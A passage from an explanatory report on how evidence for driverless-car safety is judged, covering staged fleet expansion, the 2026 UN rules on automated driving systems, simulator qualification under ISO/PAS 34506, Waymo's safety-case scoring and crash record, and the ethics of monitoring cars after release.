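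Under the model, a single mishap reduces confidence to zero. Bishop and colleagues defend this for the early months, because a serious accident in the first 100,000 kilometres would be a strong warning about a car meant to have fewer than one per 100 million kilometres. Later, some accidents are inevitable even for an acceptable car, so the developer needs methods that can take them into account.

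The model also assumes that the vehicle and its use stay the same from one stage to the next. Bishop and colleagues warn against predicting winter safety from summer driving, and note that a single test car cannot sample every region where the later fleet will drive. The stages should therefore add new conditions as deliberately as they add cars. If a company grows from 10 cars to 100 in the same dry districts and then sends all 100 out in the first heavy rain, its horizon for rain is still close to zero. Frequent software updates cause the same problem, because each one restarts the count unless the developer can show convincingly that it does not reduce safety.

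## Judging the evidence in a safety case and against later operation

Before a fleet moves to the next stage of an expansion, an assessor has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. The assessor may work for the developer, a test laboratory or an approval authority, and usually had no part in the tests. The fleet's later record on the road shows whether the decision was right, at least for failures that occur often enough to count.

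### What an assessor looks for

An assessor first checks whether the evidence matches the claim. If the claim concerns version 12 of the robotaxi's software at night, simulated runs of version 11 or in daylight do little to support it, however many there are. The assessor then asks how well the evidence represents real operation. For a simulator, this requires the full table of verdicts from matched simulated and real runs, including those where the verdicts differed. For field records, it requires a list of everything that has changed since they were collected. For near-misses, it requires a reason to think that the crashes in question develop from near-misses.

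A check is useful only if it could have failed. Sixty matched runs without glare would look the same whether or not the simulator handled glare correctly, so they are no evidence about glare. The assessor should also ask what the developer left out, such as runs the track crew abandoned or an earlier version of the pass/fail rule.

Several substitutes can miss the same fault. Suppose a developer's simulated traffic, replays of takeovers and near-miss counts all come from recordings in which the robotaxi's own software located the other road users. A pedestrian the software overlooked is missing from all three, so together they are no better than one of them at revealing this kind of fault. The assessor needs at least one piece of evidence with a different origin, for example from people who review the raw video.

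### One set of UN requirements under two treaties

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted the same technical requirements for ADS in two legal forms, because countries belong to different treaties.

Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 agreement. Twelve parties, including China, the EU, Japan and the United States, established it by consensus on 24 June, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the session report in *ADS* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. GTR 26 does not bind carmakers directly. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country should then start bringing all or part of it into its own rules, and a country that decides it cannot do so notifies the forum in writing.

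UN Regulation 185 is part of a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. In early December 2026 it was not yet in force, and the parties could still object. The United Nations (2026) had given them six months to do so in a notice dated 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth object by the end of January 2027, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force the same day, except in countries that have objected or have announced that they will not apply it yet. Objections on that scale look unlikely after the June vote.

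The rules cover passenger and goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers. They exclude driver-assistance systems, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. They also do not apply to warehouse robots or robot arms, so makers of those machines can use the reasoning behind the rules but cannot get approval under them.

### What the rules require of the evidence

The UNECE rules on automated driving systems (ADS) require a manufacturer to have a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout a vehicle's life. The manufacturer must also test the ADS in simulation, on a track and on real roads, present a safety case, and monitor the vehicles after release (GlobalAutoRegs summary). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chairs the drafting group, told the forum in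 March that the rules rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports a similarly broad performance standard in the January draft, which required an ADS to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human.

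With so few fixed tests, a lot depends on whether the manufacturer's own tests are trustworthy. An amendment that GlobalAutoRegs dates to 10 June added a paragraph requiring manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, the set of programs that produce a simulated run, such as the renderer, the traffic model and the vehicle physics. For the invented robotaxi, the scope might be dry, lit streets at up to 60 km/h, and the limitations might include dirty lenses and low sun. The assessor can then disregard any simulated run outside that scope. This paragraph may be the most useful one in the rules for judging simulation, because no one can hold a developer to a limit it hasn't written down.

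The regulation also requires evidence of coverage, meaning how much of the ODD the tests have explored. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs. Manufacturers must describe how they find scenarios for normal driving, critical situations and system failures, and explain the metrics and targets they use to judge coverage. Assessors then examine the tests for coverage, consistency and relevance. They can consider the safety case robust only if the tests reasonably cover foreseeable conditions, including those at and beyond the ODD's boundaries.

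What counts as foreseeable is partly negotiated. The regulation's annex lists the behaviour of animals as specifically as that of pedestrians and cyclists. In May, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user", and some experts asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. The drafting group agreed to return to the question in July.

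Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, overstates its case when it concludes that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation, because driving on real roads is one of the three pillars. Coverage cannot be converted into a probability of failure, as the discussion of scenario types showed, so a manufacturer could meet every coverage target without knowing how often its cars will crash. Manufacturers also propose their own targets, so the assessor has to judge whether those targets are demanding enough.

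Assessors look at the coverage of all three pillars together, so track tests can fill gaps in simulation and vice versa. This is sensible, but it gives manufacturers a reason to avoid running the same scenario in both, even though that is how one checks a simulator. Suppose a manufacturer divides its ODD into 100 types of scenario, simulates 80 of them and tests the other 20 on a track. Combined coverage is 100%, but no simulated run has a matching track run to compare it with. The assessor should therefore also ask for overlap between the pillars, especially in scenarios where the car barely copes.

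Authorities can also test for themselves. Under the January draft, according to Sidley, they may require demonstrations, audits or more testing. In April, the engineering association SAE International proposed letting assessors name situations missing from the manufacturer's tests, request evidence about them, and vary the scenarios (GlobalAutoRegs has the proposal). The European Commission proposed allowing an assessor's confirmatory tests to be virtual, as long as they stay within the toolchain's scope, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such a virtual test could expose a misreported result or a convenient choice of scenarios. But if the assessor runs it in the manufacturer's own toolchain, it will repeat any error in the simulated brakes or cameras.

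Much of the detail will come in a guidance document, which will cover frameworks for judging simulations and templates and thresholds for reporting incidents, without adding new obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The forum expects to consider adopting it in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026), so Regulation 185 could be in force for some weeks before its guidance is final. A workshop on applying both rules first met on 15 October, according to minutes listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

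According to S&P Global, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles after release and report on them, and the vehicles must carry data recorders. The June amendment requires vehicles to record images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. At 50 km/h, a car covers 97 metres in seven seconds, which is enough to show when a pedestrian came into view. A car that drives into a closed motorway lane at 100 km/h covers 194 metres in that time, and the first warning signs may be farther back. If the car hits nothing, the event may not trigger the recorder.

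### Qualifying the simulator

The UN rules require simulations to be credible but leave open how to establish credibility. In November 2026, Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had published a method for this, ISO/PAS 34506:2026. ISO uses a publicly available specification (PAS) when a document is needed sooner than a full standard would allow. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick, a co-author of the fidelity and representativeness studies described earlier, led the work with Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada, the country's transport ministry.

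The document qualifies a simulation environment at three levels: its performance, how people developed it, and how they use it. Performance alone is not enough. In the earlier example of a snowy street with dry-road grip, the renderer and the physics program may both be accurate, but the run is worthless because somebody used them wrongly.

The development level matters because matched runs compare the simulator with reality at only a few points. Records of where the brake data came from, who checked the model and what changed in the latest release give an assessor some basis for trusting the simulator between those points. A careful process is still weaker evidence than a comparison with reality, so good paperwork should not make up for poor results in matched runs.

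ISO/PAS 34506 can support the evidence for an approval under Regulation 185 but does not replace the regulation's requirements. Its principles are also meant to extend to ships and aircraft.

Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a British developer of driving software that contributed to the document, welcomed it and hoped to see it "develop further to cover the latest advances in simulation methods". He named no method, but learned simulators such as the Waymo World Model are the obvious candidates. The developer of a hand-written brake model can state the range of speeds and road surfaces it covers, but nobody can define the scope of a network with many millions of learned parameters in this way, and a small change to a text prompt may take it outside the conditions that anyone has checked. Until there is an agreed method for defining that scope, an assessor could reasonably accept generated scenes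 for finding faults but not for estimating failure rates.

The EU had binding rules on simulation before the UN did. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles and is in force, in a version consolidated on 24 March 2026. Its recitals mention the need for criteria to assess a manufacturer's validation results, "in particular validation results from virtual toolchains", and to specify which data from vehicles in use the manufacturer must report. The technical guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) includes an appendix on assessing a toolchain's credibility. A manufacturer that relies on simulation for EU approval must therefore convince the authority that its simulator is credible, as well as that its vehicle is safe.

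### Scoring claims and evidence

A full safety case may contain hundreds of claims, so an assessor needs a consistent way to compare them. Waymo first published its method for this in 2025 in *Assessing a Safety Case*. Reviewers examine each claim for procedural support, which is a formal description of the process meant to justify the claim, and implementation support, which is a demonstration that people followed that process. They score the status of the evidence separately, using detailed tables.

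For the robotaxi, a written rule on how to choose and compare matched runs would be procedural support, and the records of 60 runs that followed the rule would be implementation support. Assessing the two separately reveals different weaknesses. A young company may have run sensible tests but be unable to repeat them for the next version because nobody wrote down the procedure. An older company may have an excellent procedure that its engineers skipped before an urgent release.

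The scores are not a probability that the car is safe. A company could document its procedure perfectly, follow it exactly, and still have only 60 matched runs, which can show only that the disagreement rate is at most 4.9%. Waymo uses the method mainly to decide internally what to improve. It suits that purpose better than it would suit a public pass mark, because a company that needs a certain score will learn how to get it.

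### A worked entry

The following invented entry covers part of the night-time claim about the robotaxi. It treats braking and recognition separately because the evidence for each is different.

| | Braking | Recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | At up to 50 km/h on a dry road, version 12 stops in time if it recognises an adult at least 20 m away | On lit city streets at night, version 12 recognises an adult too late (less than 20 m away) in at most 1 in 10,000 approaches |
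| Substitute | Simulated braking, in which the car stops at least 3.8 m short | Replay of 30,000 recorded approaches, none of them late |
| Check | 60 matched track runs, with stopping points never more than 1 m apart | Reviewers marked the pedestrians in laser scans without seeing the software's output |
| Remaining error | Worn tyres and brakes, which the track car did not have | People whom both the laser and the reviewers missed; one city and one winter |
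| Withdraw the claim if | A car in service slows by less than 7 m/s² under full braking on a dry road | 4 late recognitions occur in the first 10,000 approaches in service, or 16 in the first 100,000 |

The entry makes a weaker claim than the original, which was for fewer than one collision in 100,000 encounters at speeds up to 60 km/h. At 60 km/h the car needs 22.4 metres to stop, so recognition at 20 metres would be too late. At 95% confidence, the recorded approaches support a limit of only 1 collision in 10,000 encounters, and reaching 1 in 100,000 would take ten times as many approaches. The developer can collect more approaches, restrict the speed, or cover the difference with some other argument, but the entry should state the difference openly.

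The two halves also depend on different reasoning. The recognition half relies mainly on the number of approaches. The 60 braking runs prove little by themselves, so the assessor also has to accept the earlier argument from physics and from the wide margin.

The braking condition takes effect before the claim becomes false. At 7 m/s² the car still stops about two metres short of the pedestrian, and it hits the pedestrian only if deceleration falls below about 6.1 m/s². Fleet cars measure their own deceleration, so the developer could check the condition every day.

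The recognition limits are harder to set. If the true rate were exactly the claimed 1 in 10,000, the developer would expect 10 late recognitions in 100,000 approaches and would see 16 or more about 5% of the time. A car with twice the claimed rate would reach 16 about 84% of the time. A limit below 16 would catch more cars that exceed the claimed rate but would also stop more that meet it. The developer has to fix the limit before release, because the engineers who built the system will probably explain away 16 late recognitions afterwards. The count must come from later review of the sensor data, because the car does not detect its own late recognitions.

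Waymo expects companies to refine their approval criteria as data from earlier releases accumulate. Changing a criterion is reasonable when the data show that it measured the wrong thing, but not merely because the fleet has just exceeded a limit. An assessor should therefore ask for the date of every change and the reason for it.

### Waymo's record

Waymo has the largest driverless record so far. It analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

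Chance can hardly explain this difference. Suppose that comparable drivers have two injury crashes per million miles, an invented figure. Over this distance they would have had 540, and Waymo's cars about 97. Random variation in a count of 97 puts the true reduction between about 78% and 85%. The choice of which drivers are "comparable" is a larger uncertainty, and Waymo made that choice itself. However, the analysis by Teoh and colleagues mentioned earlier also found a reduction, with 68% fewer police-reportable crashes.

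The figure is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the American average of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about three deaths in 270 million miles. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have one death or none over that distance about 20% of the time. The miles also come from successive software versions, so the average doesn't exactly describe any of them.

In the same year, Waymo's cars failed in ways that injury counts don't include. On 11 November, California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time in 2026. A week later its cars were still running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune.

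Waymo's 2026 recalls concerned flooded roads and construction zones. In late November, Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that one of the two recalls still had no fix.

These events do not contradict the 82%. The analysis ended in June, and even if it had included November, cars that entered a closure without hitting anything would not have changed the figure. A car can be much safer than a human driver on average and still do things hardly any human would, such as trying to pass a police roadblock. A count of hard braking would probably have missed the closure events too, because a car that does not recognize that a road is closed will not brake for the closure.

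Neither the 82% nor the recalls show how well simulation worked, because Waymo also tests on tracks and on public roads with people behind the wheel, and the contribution of each cannot be separated using the crash record. Testing the simulator would require comparing the injury rate it predicted before release with the rate on the road. At least four explanations for the closures fit what is publicly known, and Waymo's own test records could be used to distinguish them.

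| Explanation | What the test records would contain | What Waymo would have to improve |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tested this kind of closure | No such scenario | The search for scenarios |
| The simulated car passed | Passes in closures like the real ones | The simulator, or how it represents cones, signs and police cars |
| The simulated car failed, but the failure seemed rare enough to accept | Failures, with an estimate of their frequency | The operational profile, or the judgement of acceptable risk |
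| A later software version introduced the fault | Passes by an earlier version only | Retesting after updates |

Only the second explanation would be a case of false confidence in the simulator. The recall over flooded roads could easily be mistaken for such a case, because a flooded cul-de-sac was among the scenes Waymo used to present its world model in February. But the recall does not show that the world model was wrong, and the ability to generate such a scene does not show that Waymo tested its cars' decisions in it or that the generated water looked like real water to the software.

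The events do show that the evidence available before release did not prevent these failures, whatever the reason. An assessor should now treat any claim about closures as withdrawn until Waymo has new evidence. This also raises a question about the city streets, which have construction zones too. Low speeds make a mistake there less dangerous, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

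### Approval and experiment

Eriksson, a critic of the current approach, argued in November 2026 that approval has become a continuing experiment on the public. This description is largely right. Deaths are too rare for anyone to know an ADS's death rate before release, and relying on monitoring means accepting that some of the evidence will come from public streets. Passengers choose to ride, but pedestrians never agreed to take part. Releasing an ADS and then monitoring it is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the European expert group's principle that experiments should not endanger road users' lives.

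The regulators' case for monitoring starts from the same arithmetic. If a fault appears once in a million rides, a test fleet giving 1,000 supervised rides a week would take about 19 years, on average, to encounter it. A service the size of Waymo's would encounter it every two weeks. If an authority approved a car once and never looked again, the fault would remain. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the monitoring framework is meant to promote safety over the life of the vehicles. The motoring federation FIA took a similar view after the June vote. Its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, said the rules should not count as "the definitive validation of this technology" (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

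Supporters can add that the alternative, human driving, also endangers people who have not agreed to it and, by Waymo's figures, injures more of them. This is a strong argument for letting an established service continue. It is weaker for a new company's first hundred cars, for which no such figures exist. Another company's record cannot be used instead, because its cars and software are different. The case for releasing those first cars rests entirely on supervised driving and substitute evidence, and a simulation that overstates their safety puts people at risk without their knowing it.

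So Eriksson's objection is strongest where monitoring replaces evidence that the developer could have gathered beforehand. It is weaker where the developer has written down what it expects, starts with few vehicles, and has committed to stopping at a stated point. The November events are not encouraging about such commitments. If Waymo had a condition for withdrawing its claims about closed roads, that condition did not end the freeway rides before California acted.

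Monitoring also has the weaknesses of any field record. The manufacturer collects the data, and dangers that the car fails to detect may be missing from it. If the final guidance ties reporting thresholds mainly to injury or damage, a car that drives through a construction closure without hitting anything may never appear in a report, although that event would be among the most useful to know about for the next version's safety case.
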